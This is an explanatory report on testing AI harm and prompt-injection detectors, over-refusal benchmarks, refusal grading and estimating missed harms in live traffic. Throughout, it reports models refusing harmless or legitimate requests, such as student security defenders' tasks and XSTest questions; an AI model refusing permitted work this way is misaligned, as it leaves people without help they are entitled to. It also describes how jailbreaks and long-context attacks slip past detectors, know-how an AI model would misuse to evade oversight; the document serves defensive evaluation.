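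The worst result came from removing the 16 directions in activation space that best identify a prompt's dataset. Accuracy rose by 21 points on LLMail but fell by 34 on InjecAgent. Removing 16 random directions had almost no effect, so the dataset-identifying directions probably also carry information about harm. A builder therefore can't expect to remove information about a prompt's source without losing some that the detector needs.

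### Withholding a harm category

A detector may do well on a new dataset because another dataset in its training data contains the same kind of harm. Builders can test for this by withholding all the datasets in a harm category together. When Fomin withheld both AdvBench and HarmBench, accuracy on them fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. Training on one had evidently helped the probe detect harm in the other.

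For jailbreaks and for prompt injections, withholding the whole category reduced performance by at most one further point. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Fomin's grouping leaves Jayavibhav and Qualifire out of the jailbreak category even though both contain jailbreaks. To withhold a harm properly, the builder has to remove its examples from every dataset, which requires labelling each prompt by category, not just each dataset.

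The test in *ProGuard* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) sounds similar but measures a different ability. ProGuard is a guard model for text and images that reads a list of harm categories along with each input. Yu and colleagues removed half the categories from this list at test time but did not change the training data. The guard then had to decide whether an unsafe item fitted any remaining category and, if not, propose a name for the missing one.

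On seven test sets, ProGuard's F1 for detecting when an item's category was missing from the list was between 0.57 and 0.68. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.15 to 0.43 and GPT-4o-mini 0.32 to 0.57, because both tended to assign such items to one of the remaining categories. ProGuard's training included this task, with categories removed at random.

ProGuard's scores are also less impressive than the comparison suggests. If half the unsafe items belong to removed categories, and F1 counts "no category fits" as the positive answer, a guard that always gave this answer would score 0.67. Much of ProGuard's lead may therefore come from giving that answer more often than the other guards. A guard that can tell when no category fits could help an operator find gaps in a policy, but the test doesn't show that it would catch a harm absent from its training data.

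### Withholding a deployment setting

A detector can also fail on a familiar harm when people use the product differently. To test their Gemini probes for this, Kramár and colleagues took ordinary harmless traffic for training from one Google product, and took the harmless traffic for setting the threshold and testing from another. They excluded coding prompts from the threshold data and used only coding prompts in the test data. This is a demanding test for a cyberattack detector, since ordinary coding requests resemble requests for attack code.

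The researchers made the very long test inputs by surrounding short requests with code that Gemini had recalled from public repositories. They hid attacks in similar material, either at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. The harmless inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

The table compares three probes with a prompted classifier, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The linear probe averages its score over all tokens. The attention probe learns how much weight to give each token. The windowed probe computes a weighted average for every run of ten tokens and uses the highest.

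| Test setting | Kind of input in training? | Linear | Attention | Windowed | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless inputs flagged** | | | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | yes, from another product | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Short look-alikes | yes | 11.4% | 10.1% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Look-alikes over several turns | yes | 8.2% | 3.3% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Long prompts | no | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
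| **Attacks missed** | | | | | |
| Short attacks | yes | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks over several turns | yes | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Long attacks | no | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Known jailbreaks | no | 70.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Machine-generated attacks | no | 47.6% | 43.4% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The change of product had little effect on performance, with at most 1.1% of ordinary prompts flagged. Longer prompts hurt performance far more. A 100-token request makes up about 0.01% of a 900,000-token prompt, so it barely changes the linear probe's average. The attention probe did little better, missing 88% of long attacks compared with 10% of short ones.

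Scoring a prompt by its most suspicious token causes the opposite problem, false alarms, because a long prompt has more harmless tokens that might score high. One such probe missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82% of long harmless prompts. The windowed probe avoids both problems without any long prompts in training. Training the attention probe on long prompts also worked, reducing its miss rate on long attacks to 1.3%, but training took 22 times the resources.

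Including a setting in training did not guarantee good results. All three probes missed more than a quarter of the multi-turn attacks, possibly because the training set contained only 41 such attacks. The figures for multi-turn look-alikes are also imprecise. They are all multiples of 1/61, so the test probably used just 61 conversations, and the difference between 3.3% and 11.5% would be five conversations.

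The windowed probe's results on long attacks may overstate how well it would do on new ones. Kramár and colleagues trained it without long prompts, but they developed their new designs to handle long inputs and compared them on the long test set, so those results influenced which probe they favoured. A new set of long prompts, preferably from real users, would be a more independent test.

Kramár and colleagues report that a cascade of the windowed probe and a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a lower weighted error than either detector alone. Flash missed about half as many machine-generated and multi-turn attacks as the probe, while the probe did better on look-alikes, long attacks and known jailbreaks. Flash judged about 8% of prompts in the cascade, although an appendix puts the share at about 3%. The cascade can also outperform Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost.

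The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the cost saving is better established than the accuracy gain. A cascade also cannot correct the probe's confident mistakes. If a new kind of attack scores below the lower threshold, the cascade never sends it to Flash.

### When a withheld source is not really new

A small gap between the two kinds of test may mean that a detector handles new sources well, or that the withheld source overlaps with the training data. Fomin found that 10.5% of the prompts in the collection, all of them harmless, had exact duplicates in another dataset. When one copy is in the withheld dataset, the other stays in training, which makes the measured false-positive rate too low. Fomin expects that removing the duplicates would widen the gap.

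*Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025), an IBM comparison of 15 defences, found much smaller gaps. The researchers trained four classifiers on data from 18 datasets, then tested them on new prompts from those datasets and on prompts from nine others. Precision depends on the share of malicious prompts, which was 16% in the first test set and 3.5% in the second, so the table instead gives false-positive rates calculated from the reported precision.

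| Classifier | AUROC, known / new datasets | Detection rate, known / new | False-positive rate, known / new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest (word counts) | 0.990 / 0.951 | 62% / 40% | 0.1% / 0.0% |
| BERT | 0.994 / 0.945 | 92% / 75% | 0.5% / 3.1% |
| GPT-2 | 0.994 / 0.969 | 86% / 76% | 0.3% / 1.2% |
| DeBERTa | 0.996 / 0.976 | 96% / 91% | 0.4% / 2.9% |

AUROC fell by only two to five points, but DeBERTa, the best of the four, flagged harmless prompts from the new datasets about seven times as often.

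The new attacks may also have been fairly similar to those in the training data, which included jailbreaks collected from the internet. The withheld data included two more collections of public role-play jailbreaks. Zizzo and colleagues removed duplicates, but this doesn't remove different prompts built on the same idea.

DeBERTa also compared well with much larger models. On the new datasets, it caught 91% of attacks, while Llama Guard 2 caught 50% with a similar false-positive rate. Zizzo and colleagues suggest that public datasets may already represent the variety of jailbreaks well, so a small classifier is enough. They also suggest that larger models may handle unfamiliar attacks better, but that the available test data may be too narrow to show it. The results cannot distinguish between these explanations. For defences that others trained, the split between known and new datasets is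 not meaningful, because any of the test prompts could have been in their training data.

Withheld datasets are also old, so they may not reflect changes in traffic. Nobody wrote their examples to defeat the detector being tested, either. The closest available substitute for future traffic is a recent, labelled sample from the operator's own service, which the builder can treat as one more withheld group.

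A builder without such a sample should plan around the worst results on withheld data, since attackers look for whatever the detector handles badly. Fomin's probe caught between 43% and 99% of the prompts in the six wholly malicious datasets when each was withheld, so an operator who expected the average rate could badly misjudge how much of the next kind of attack the probe would catch.

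## Building and maintaining refusal test lists

Builders can also test the model behind a detector by measuring its refusal rate on a fixed list of prompts. A refusal of a harmless prompt is called an over-refusal.

The refusal rate depends on the model, any filters around it, and the system prompt, which contains the standing instructions an operator gives before a conversation starts. When Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *OR-Bench*, used a system prompt to tell GPT-3.5-turbo to be helpful and safe, its refusal rate rose by about 35 percentage points on the harmful prompts in their list, but also by about 55 points on the harmless ones.

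Filters probably explain many refusals by recent Claude models. Four of them refused between 41% and 80% of the items in *GlobeBench* (2026), which tests how well models simulate environments in text. Anthropic cited a restriction on harmful cyber content in 99.4% of these refusals. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Opus 5 would have scored almost the same (44.9% and 44.2%) without the refused items, so a filter can make one model look less capable than another.

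Small changes to a prompt can greatly change how often a model refuses. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) had models choose between a sure option and a gamble. Opus 5.5 refused one task on 89% of calls when the gamble came first and on 1% when the sure option came first. Which model refuses more also depends on the test list. Opus 5 refused nothing in that study, but it refused 64% of the GlobeBench items, compared with 41% for Opus 5.5.

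### Why harmful prompts need harmless counterparts

A refusal test list needs both harmful and harmless prompts, because a model can get a perfect score on the harmful ones by refusing everything and on the harmless ones by answering everything. In Cui and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5-turbo-0125 and GPT-4-turbo each refused 12.7% of a set of difficult harmless prompts, so they would have looked equally good on that set alone. But GPT-3.5-turbo answered 38% of 600 harmful prompts, while GPT-4-turbo answered only 3.5%. Across the 32 models tested, those that refused more harmful prompts usually refused more harmless ones too (rank correlation 0.89).

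The most informative harmless prompts closely resemble harmful ones. XSTest, for example, contrasts a request to kill a Python process with a request to kill a person. The wording is nearly the same, so a model that answers one and refuses the other must have responded to the difference in meaning.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) extends this design to sets of three prompts. Each set contains the same protein-design task for a benign, a borderline and a "dual-use" target. In one set, the task is to design a protein that binds to the target, and the targets are a human receptor, a tuberculosis protein and a bacterial toxin. On the same 141 prompts, 19 models tested in May 2026 had refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%.

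Weidener and colleagues use Youden's J, the detection rate minus the false-positive rate, to measure how well a model separates the risk levels. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, 0.787, but only the seventh-highest refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7's J was 65% lower than that of earlier versions. It was no better at detecting dual-use prompts, so it must have refused more of the less risky ones.

J is only as reliable as the labels used to calculate it. The researchers label a prompt dual-use if its target is a listed toxin or comes from a tightly regulated organism, whatever the user wants to do. A request to design a protein that binds to a listed toxin is therefore labelled dual-use, even though the protein might help to neutralise the toxin. A high J shows that a model's refusals follow the official lists, but not that they prevent harm. A builder who adopts this design should have experts judge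 the requests as well as the targets.

### Three public lists

For *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote harmless questions based on sources of confusion such as words with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?") and violence in video games, then edited them to create harmful ones. Llama 2 with its original system prompt fully refused 38% of the harmless questions and partly refused another 21.6%. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4%, mostly questions about the private details of fictional characters.

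Röttger and colleagues warn that their test can reveal a model's weakness on a type of question but can't prove a general strength. Their questions are short, in English and not part of a longer conversation. They also quickly became too easy. Cui and colleagues report that by 2024, Llama-3-70B could answer nearly all 250 harmless questions properly.

OR-Bench uses language models to produce prompts in bulk. Mixtral, a model with few safety restrictions, wrote 2,000 harmful prompts in each of ten categories, then rewrote each one into five prompts meant to sound harmful without being so. Three other models voted on whether the results were harmless, and about 80,000 prompts remained. A hard subset contains the roughly 1,000 prompts that at least three leading models had refused.

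*FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used a contest between models to produce its prompts. One model writes a harmless prompt that sounds dangerous, and another judges whether it is unsafe. If at least one of several further models refuses the prompt, a final model checks that it is harmless. Otherwise the first model tries again using the feedback. The dataset has 16,000 prompts in 44 categories, including 1,100 test prompts that people checked.

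On average, the same group of models refused 12.1% of XSTest's harmless prompts, 6.2% of OR-Bench's and 40.5% of FalseReject's. FalseReject kept only prompts that some model had refused, which partly explains its high figure. OR-Bench's hard subset has the same bias, and Claude 2.1 refused 99.8% of it, compared with 73% of the full list. Neither figure estimates what share of ordinary requests a model refuses, although Cui and colleagues consider the full list a better guide to normal use.

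Selecting prompts that models refuse can also concentrate labelling errors. In a check against human labels, OR-Bench's three voting models passed 16% of harmful prompts as harmless. Cui and colleagues estimate that at most about 1.8% of the 80,000 accepted prompts, or about 1,400, are harmful. Models are more likely to refuse harmful prompts, so the hard subset probably contains a larger share of them. People should reread the prompts that models refuse most often before counting those refusals as errors.

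### How the category mix changes a ranking

A list that covers few harms can rank models in the wrong order for a particular service. Like the overall detection rate, the overall refusal rate weights each category by its share of the list. The table applies this weighting to two categories from OR-Bench's hard subset. All the prompts are harmless, so a lower refusal rate is better.

| Category or list | GPT-3.5-turbo-0125 | GPT-4-turbo |
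|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 22.2% | 16.0% |
| Deception | 4.4% | 13.4% |
| List with 70% privacy, 30% deception | 16.9% | 15.2% |
| List with 30% privacy, 70% deception | 9.7% | 14.2% |

GPT-4-turbo does better than GPT-3.5-turbo on the list with more privacy prompts, but worse on the list with more deception prompts. The ranking of the same two models reverses when privacy prompts make up about 59% of the list.

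GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo tie at 12.7% partly because the hard subset has more prompts about privacy and illegal activity than about other topics. If all ten categories counted equally, their refusal rates would be 10.4% and 12.5%. The category rates are also imprecise. The rates for deception suggest that the category has about 89 prompts, so the models differ there by only about eight refusals.

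Operators can reweight published category rates to suit their own traffic, but not for categories missing from the list.

### Training on the test

A model may also score high because its training data included the list or similar prompts. Zhang and colleagues trained models on 12,000 general examples, with and without 1,300 examples from FalseReject, and measured the share of harmless prompts that the models answered at least in part. For Llama-3-8B, adding the FalseReject examples raised this share from 57% to 99% on FalseReject's test prompts, but only from 45% to 65% on OR-Bench's hard subset. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the share rose from 66% to 99% on FalseReject's prompts and from 53% to 77% on OR-Bench's.

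The training therefore reduced over-refusal, but FalseReject's own test exaggerated the improvement because its prompts came from the same procedure as the training prompts. A developer who published only the FalseReject score could claim to have almost eliminated over-refusal, even though Llama-3-8B still refused about a third of the OR-Bench prompts.

To check whether a model has trained on a public test list, a tester can write new prompts to the same specification, keep them private and compare the model's scores on the two sets. If the model does much better on the public prompts, it may have trained on them, or the new prompts may be harder. To help show which explanation is right, the tester can also run both sets on a model that predates the public list, since that model cannot have trained on either.

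Developers can respond to a test's results without contaminating the test. After Röttger and colleagues published early XSTest results, Meta removed Llama 2's default system prompt, partly because of their criticism. Full refusals of XSTest's harmless questions fell from 38% to 14%, and the change applied to users as well as to the test.

### When scores stop separating models

A list is saturated when most models score so close to perfect that their scores no longer show which models are better. If a model refuses none of XSTest's 250 harmless questions, its true refusal rate on such questions could still be as high as 1.2%. A service that gets a million similar requests a day might refuse anywhere from almost none to 12,000 of them.

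OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models, show how one developer dealt with saturation. The *GPT-4.5 System Card* used four sets: a standard refusal set, a harder one, XSTest's harmless questions and the most toxic conversations in WildChat. The *o3 and o4-mini System Card* kept the standard and harder sets and noted that recent models did very well on the standard one.

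In its card for *ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI then called the standard set relatively saturated and added "Production Benchmarks", conversations representative of real use. In the *GPT-5* card, it repeated its plan to stop publishing the standard set, which no longer gave a useful signal of small changes in safety. The 2026 cards for *GPT-5.4 Thinking* and *GPT-5.5 Instant* report results on the Production Benchmarks, which OpenAI built around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well.

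The new set resembles actual use more closely, and its difficult cases leave room for scores to improve. But choosing cases that existing models failed favours new models. Suppose an old and a new model each mishandle one request in a hundred, but not the same ones. On a list of the old model's failures, the old model fails every time and the new one fails about 1% of the time, although they are equally good. The effect on OpenAI's figures is probably smaller, since the set may include several models' failures. A developer can avoid this bias by also reporting results on a random sample of traffic, or reduce it by adding the new model's failures to the list before comparing the models.

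### Refused requests from security defenders

Real requests can reveal over-refusals that test writers overlook. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), a study from the data company Scale AI, tested three models from 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B) on 2,390 requests from a US student competition. The students defended computer systems against professional attackers, so every request came from a legitimate defender.

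They refused 12.2% of the requests overall, but 43.8% of those about securing systems, 34.3% of those about analysing malware and none of those about analysing logs. They refused 30.5% of requests with words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the rest. The two sets of requests probably also differed in what the students wanted, so the words may not explain the whole gap.

Models refused 21.8% of requests that stated the work was authorised, using phrases such as "blue team" (the usual name for defenders), compared with 11.6% of other requests. When the researchers had a language model remove these statements from the refused requests, the rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models treat a claim of authorisation as a sign that a request is sensitive, or as a familiar jailbreak technique.

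This evidence is weaker than it first appears. The researchers rewrote only refused requests, so the refusal rate could fall but not rise. They do not report resending the requests unchanged, which might also have produced some answers. In their published example, the rewriting also replaced "to train our cyber athletes" with "to enhance our skills", so more changed than the claim of authorisation. Judging by the percentages, only about 120 to 150 requests contained such claims, so the drop is probably about ten refusals. A better test would rewrite every request that mentions authorisation and send both versions several times.

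The list also contains no requests from attackers. A model cannot verify a user's claim to be a defender, so a change that makes it refuse fewer defenders may also help attackers who make the same claim. The study measures how much refusals hinder defenders, but a developer would also need matched harmful requests to decide which refusals to remove.

### The grader is a second reference

A refusal rate depends on who or what decides that an answer is a refusal. Campbell and colleagues searched for phrases such as "I can't help" and "potentially malicious", but the second might well appear in a helpful answer about malware. In a sample of 200 answers, the search labelled 50% as refusals, while human graders labelled 35%. The two methods agreed on 80% of the answers, so the search wrongly counted 35 answers as refusals and missed five real ones.

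Campbell and colleagues conclude that their published rates are upper bounds, but this doesn't necessarily follow. A sample with 50% apparent refusals must have contained far more of them than the full data, where the rate was 12.2%. Suppose the researchers sampled 100 answers that the phrase search had counted as refusals and 100 that it had not. Then 65% of the first group and 5% of the second were real refusals, and the corrected overall rate is:

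0.122 × 65% + 0.878 × 5% = 12.3%

The two kinds of error would almost cancel out overall, but they might not within a category such as malware analysis, where the rate could still be too high.

A refusal rate also depends on what counts as a refusal. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026), a summary for Scale, describes the 12.2% as "outright" refusals, but the original study also counted deflections and vague advice.

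Röttger and colleagues graded the same XSTest answers in three ways. The table counts full and partial refusals together.

| Model and prompts | Human graders | Phrase matching | GPT-4 as grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original system prompt, harmless | 59.6% | 48.4% | 36.0% |
| GPT-4, harmless | 8.4% | 13.2% | 6.4% |
| Llama 2, no system prompt, harmful | 100% | 95.5% | 73.0% |
| Mistral with safety prompt, harmful | 96.5% | 67.0% | 68.5% |
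| GPT-4, harmful | 99.5% | 96.0% | 88.0% |

Phrase matching counted GPT-4's answer to a question about a dead hamster as a refusal because it began "I'm sorry to hear". GPT-4 as a grader missed many partial refusals. Phrase matching, GPT-4 grading and human grading all ranked the five models tested in the same order on harmless prompts. On harmful prompts, however, human graders found that Llama 2 without a system prompt refused slightly more often than GPT-4, while GPT-4 grading put GPT-4's refusal rate 15 points above Llama 2's.

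Cui and colleagues found that phrase matching differed from GPT-4's grading by 2.4 points for GPT-3.5-turbo and 1.2 points for Llama-3-70B. This supports using phrase matching, which is cheaper, for their 80,000 prompts, but two automatic graders can make the same errors, so people still need to check a sample.

Partial answers cause much of the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues use a separate label for answers that help safely but withhold anything dangerous. On FalseReject, Mistral-7B fully complied with 82% of prompts and was at least partly helpful on 99%. For Llama-3.1-405B, the figures were 56% and 75%. In *RefusalBench*, nine of 18 models often hedged but still helped with dual-use prompts, which counting only refusals would miss. A grader should therefore use at least three labels: full answer, partial answer and refusal.

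To compare graders fairly, a builder should run them all on the same stored answers. Hu's Safety-Flag tests 13 systems on the same items for a related task, deciding whether to flag a text. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of harmless items and missed 8% of harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% and missed 54%. Because the items were the same, the difference comes from the models.

The answer format also affected the models' decisions. The models chose between option A, "flag", and option B, "do not flag". Hu swapped the letters for four models on three datasets. In four of the 12 combinations, the model's errors changed from mostly false alarms to mostly missed harm, or the reverse. A builder who uses a language model to grade refusals should therefore run it with the labels in both orders, and have people judge the answers where its verdict changes.

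## Estimating what the detector misses in use

Live traffic, unlike a test list, has no labels until someone reads it. Reviewers usually read only the prompts the detector flags, so they learn which flags were false alarms but never see the harmful prompts the detector missed. If a company counts only the harm its reviewers have confirmed, the detector seems to have caught all of it.

Medical researchers call this verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) illustrates it with a hypothetical screening programme. A scan looks abnormal in 100 patients and normal in 400. Doctors biopsy 75 of the patients with abnormal scans and find cancer in 50. They biopsy 40 of those with normal scans and find cancer in five. Among the biopsied patients, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But only one in ten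 patients with normal scans had a biopsy, so that group probably has about 50 cancers. By the same reasoning, the group with abnormal scans has about 67, so the scan caught closer to 57% of all cancers (67 of 117).

Machine-learning researchers call a closely related problem "selective labels". D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for evaluating a new system come from the decision process it is meant to improve. With harm detectors, the labels often also serve as scoring examples for the next version, so one version's gaps can carry over to the next.

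### How the gap grows over two updates

Suppose 1,000 harmful prompts arrive each month: 600 ask for messages that impersonate a bank, and 400 ask for help with romance scams. The detector always catches 90% of the bank scams. For simplicity, suppose the share of romance scams it catches equals their share of the harmful examples in its scoring reference. Both shares start at 40%, which matches the share of romance scams among the harmful prompts that arrive. At each update, the builder replaces the harmful examples with those that reviewers confirmed in the previous month.

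| Version | Romance scams in the reference | Bank scams caught | Romance scams caught | True detection rate | Rate among labelled prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40% | 540 of 600 | 160 of 400 | 70% | 100% |
| After one update | 160 of 700 (23%) | 540 of 600 | 91 of 400 | 63% | 100% |
| After two updates | 91 of 631 (14%) | 540 of 600 | 58 of 400 | 60% | 100% |

The builder used only correct labels from real traffic, yet the detector got worse each time. Real detectors don't follow such a simple rule, and the decline would be slower if the builder added the new examples to the old ones. But a new kind of scam that the detector never flags would not enter the reference either way.

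Insurers face the same problem when they investigate only the claims with the highest predicted chance of fraud. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025) reports simulations in which this practice could prevent a model from learning which claims were fraudulent, however many claims the insurer investigated. Choosing claims at random, but giving more suspicious claims a higher chance of selection, appeared to solve the problem.

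### Labelling a random sample of unflagged prompts

The most direct way to measure misses is to label a random sample of the prompts the detector did not flag. Suppose a service receives one million prompts, of which 1,000 are harmful. The detector catches 700 of them and raises 10,000 false alarms, so 989,300 prompts go unflagged. The 300 misses make up 0.03% of these. A random sample of 3,000 unflagged prompts contains 0.9 misses on average and has a 40% chance of containing none.

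Unflagged traffic can contain misses even when a sample of it contains none. If the miss rate among unflagged prompts were 0.1%, a sample of 3,000 would still contain no misses 5% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰). The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is therefore 0.1%, or about 990 misses in the whole traffic. With that many misses, the detection rate would be only about 41% (700/1,690), so the detector could be missing more than half of all harm.

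If reviewers instead found one miss, they would estimate 330 misses and a detection rate of 68%. This is close to the true 70%, but only by luck, since the lower bound is now 31%. Cronin and Vickers make the same point about their screening programme. The corrected detection rate would be 77% if doctors had found two cancers among the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans, 87% if they had found one, and 100% if they had found none.

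A precise estimate takes far more labels. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) examines how online platforms could meet an EU requirement to report how accurate their automated moderation is. It calculates that estimating a miss rate of 0.1% to within 20% of its value, with 95% confidence, takes labels for about 96,000 randomly chosen items. By the same formula, the example's miss rate of 0.03% takes about 317,000. The estimated number of misses would then typically be between 240 and 360, and the estimated detection rate between 66% and 74%.

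Overall accuracy is much easier to estimate but nearly useless for showing how much harm a detector misses. The detector in the example correctly classifies about 99% of prompts, and one that flagged nothing would correctly classify about 99.9%. Wei and colleagues built a keyword filter for online comments that was right almost 95% of the time but caught only 33% of toxic comments.

### Sampling where misses are more likely

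Reviewers can find more misses with the same effort if they sample some unflagged prompts more heavily than others. In stratified sampling, the builder divides the unflagged prompts into groups, labels a random sample from each and combines the results:

estimated misses = sum over all groups of (prompts in the group × share of its sample that is harmful)

Suppose 200 of the 300 misses are among the 20,000 unflagged prompts with scores closest to the threshold. Reviewers label 500 of these and 2,500 of the other 969,300. They expect to find five misses near the threshold and will probably find none elsewhere. Each labeled prompt near the threshold represents 40 prompts (20,000/500), so five misses there give an estimate of 200. Without this weighting, five misses in 3,000 labeled prompts would give an estimate of about 1,650 misses and a detection rate of 30%.

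The weighted estimate gives a detection rate of 78%, which is too high because the sample contains none of the 100 misses with lower scores. A sample drawn this way has a 23% chance of containing at least one. A single one would count as 388 misses and lower the estimated detection rate to 54%. The estimated number of misses is correct on average, but the estimate from one sample of this size can be badly wrong. Stratified sampling is more useful with a larger budget. With this split, estimating the number of misses to within 20% takes about 150,000 labels, less than half as many as simple random sampling needs.

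Wei and colleagues recommend using a classifier's scores to form groups of equal size, then labelling a few prompts in each to see how mixed they are. Most of the remaining labels should go to groups that are large, mixed or both. In their simulations, this method, called stratified sampling, saved up to half the labels. When they looked for personal attacks in six Reddit communities, it needed 15% to 42% fewer labels than random sampling, even though the classifier was trained on a different community. A poor classifier wastes labels but does not bias the estimate, because people still judge every sampled prompt.

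*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that samples content at Pinterest. An item's chance of selection rises with its views and with a risk score from existing safety models, and is never zero. The system then weights each violation in the sample by the inverse of its chance of selection. In three policy areas, these samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples drawn by views alone.

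But builders can favour high scores too much. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, raising the risk scores to the fourth power made the confidence interval 2.9 times as wide as it was with the original scores. Low-scoring violations became so unlikely to be sampled that the few selected got very large weights.

### What targeted samples still miss

Some misses have scores far from the threshold. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026), researchers collected 336 posts that Bluesky, a social network, had not labelled as harmful but that closely resembled posts it had. Bluesky's open-source rule engine flagged 47. Two annotators read the other 289 and judged 36 unsafe. Of these, 22 had scores just below the threshold, so reviewers who sampled only there would not have found the other 14. The share of misses far from the threshold may be higher in general, because the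 researchers looked only at posts similar to those already labelled harmful.

Some attacks score lower than harmless text, as SAA attacks on Llama-3 usually did with HiddenDetect. Reviewers who read only prompts near the threshold would rarely see such attacks.

A second detector can help find such attacks if it works differently from the first. Suppose it flags 10,000 of the 989,300 prompts that the first let through, and these include 240 of the 300 misses. A random sample of 1,000 from this group would contain about 24 misses, compared with 0.3 in a sample of 1,000 from all the prompts the first detector let through. But the other 60 misses would be among the 979,300 prompts that neither detector flagged, or about one in 16,000. If the detectors were trained on the same public datasets, they probably miss many of the same attacks, and more than 60 would remain among those prompts.

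*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI selected user data to train a moderation model. OpenAI combined a random sample with texts that the model scored high and texts that it scored close to 0.5, where it was least certain. About 40% of the texts chosen by the combined method were undesired, compared with 3.4% of a random sample. The random sample was still necessary, because reviewers who saw only texts with high or uncertain scores would miss any harm that the model confidently scored as harmless.

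Markov and colleagues wanted training examples, not an estimate of misses. A builder who wants both from the same labels has to record each prompt's chance of being selected for labeling, because nobody can calculate the weights for the estimate later without it.

### Letting a language model do the labelling

Few companies can pay people to label 150,000 prompts. Dobi and colleagues have a language model label between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day for each policy area, and people check a random subset. For rare harms, the main danger is that the model labels harmless items as harmful. If violations make up 0.1% of items and the model labels 0.1% of harmless items as violations, about half of the apparent violations are harmless.

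The effect is larger still in the example of one million prompts. A random sample of 100,000 unflagged prompts contains about 30 misses, but a language model with the same error rate would also mark about 100 harmless prompts as harmful. Taken at face value, the 130 apparent misses would put the detection rate at 35% instead of 70%. Dobi and colleagues give a standard correction:

corrected rate = (measured rate − f) / (r − f)

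Here f is the share of harmless items that the model wrongly labels harmful, and r is the share of harmful items that it labels correctly. With a measured rate of 0.13%, f at 0.1% and r at 100%, the corrected miss rate is 0.03%. With f at 0.12%, it would be 0.01%. Having people reread all 130 prompts and discard those wrongly labelled harmful is safer than estimating f. The builder still has to estimate r, because nobody has reread the harmful prompts that the model labelled harmless.

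### Finding harms that nobody listed

To look for harms that the policy omits, a builder can group conversations by content instead of sorting them into preset categories. Anthropic's Clio system does this (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). A language model first summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. An algorithm then groups similar summaries, and a language model names and describes each group. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

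To look for misses, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate how concerning each conversation was on a scale from 1 to 5. For each group of conversations, they compared the average rating with the share that Anthropic's classifiers had flagged. The two measures generally agreed (correlation 0.71), but some groups had high ratings and few flags. The classifiers often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of conversations in a group about unconstrained role-play with sensitive themes. This comparison cannot reveal a harm that both Claude and the classifiers miss, although a person who reads the group descriptions might notice it.

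Grouping can also reveal abuse that is invisible in any single conversation. Clio found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules on its own, so reviewers labelling them one at a time would have marked them all harmless. Further investigation showed that the accounts were working together, and Anthropic removed them.

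Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio is not useful for finding rare events, such as a single case of extreme misuse, and that it cannot prove a harm is absent. Clio also doesn't provide a detection rate, but a builder can treat a suspicious group of conversations as one stratum in a stratified sample and label some of them.

User reports can also reveal harms the detector missed, but they are incomplete. Dobi and colleagues note that many harms go unreported and that people do not report content they were looking for. Someone who asks a chatbot for a scam message won't report the answer, and the victim never sees the conversation. Wei and colleagues add that people can report content maliciously. Reports also don't fully correct the feedback loop. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and Neville, 2017) models software that sends police to areas where police have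 already recorded crimes. Reports from residents weakened the loop but did not remove it without further corrections.

Outside experts may know of harms that no detector or user has reported, such as a new scam that a bank's fraud team sees every week. The builder can write a few prompts based on their description, search the unflagged traffic for similar ones and label the results. This can show that the detector misses the scam, but not how often, because the search may also miss some cases. Some outsiders can now study usage directly. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced a pilot in August 2026 that lets external researchers run studies with Clio.

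### Privacy and the people who read the samples

Nearly all unflagged prompts come from people who have done nothing wrong, and some contain medical, financial or other private details. In the example, reviewers would read about 3,300 randomly sampled prompts for every miss they found. Builders can reduce the intrusion on users' privacy by removing names and other identifying details before review, as Markov and colleagues did, and by limiting who may read the sample and how long the company keeps it.

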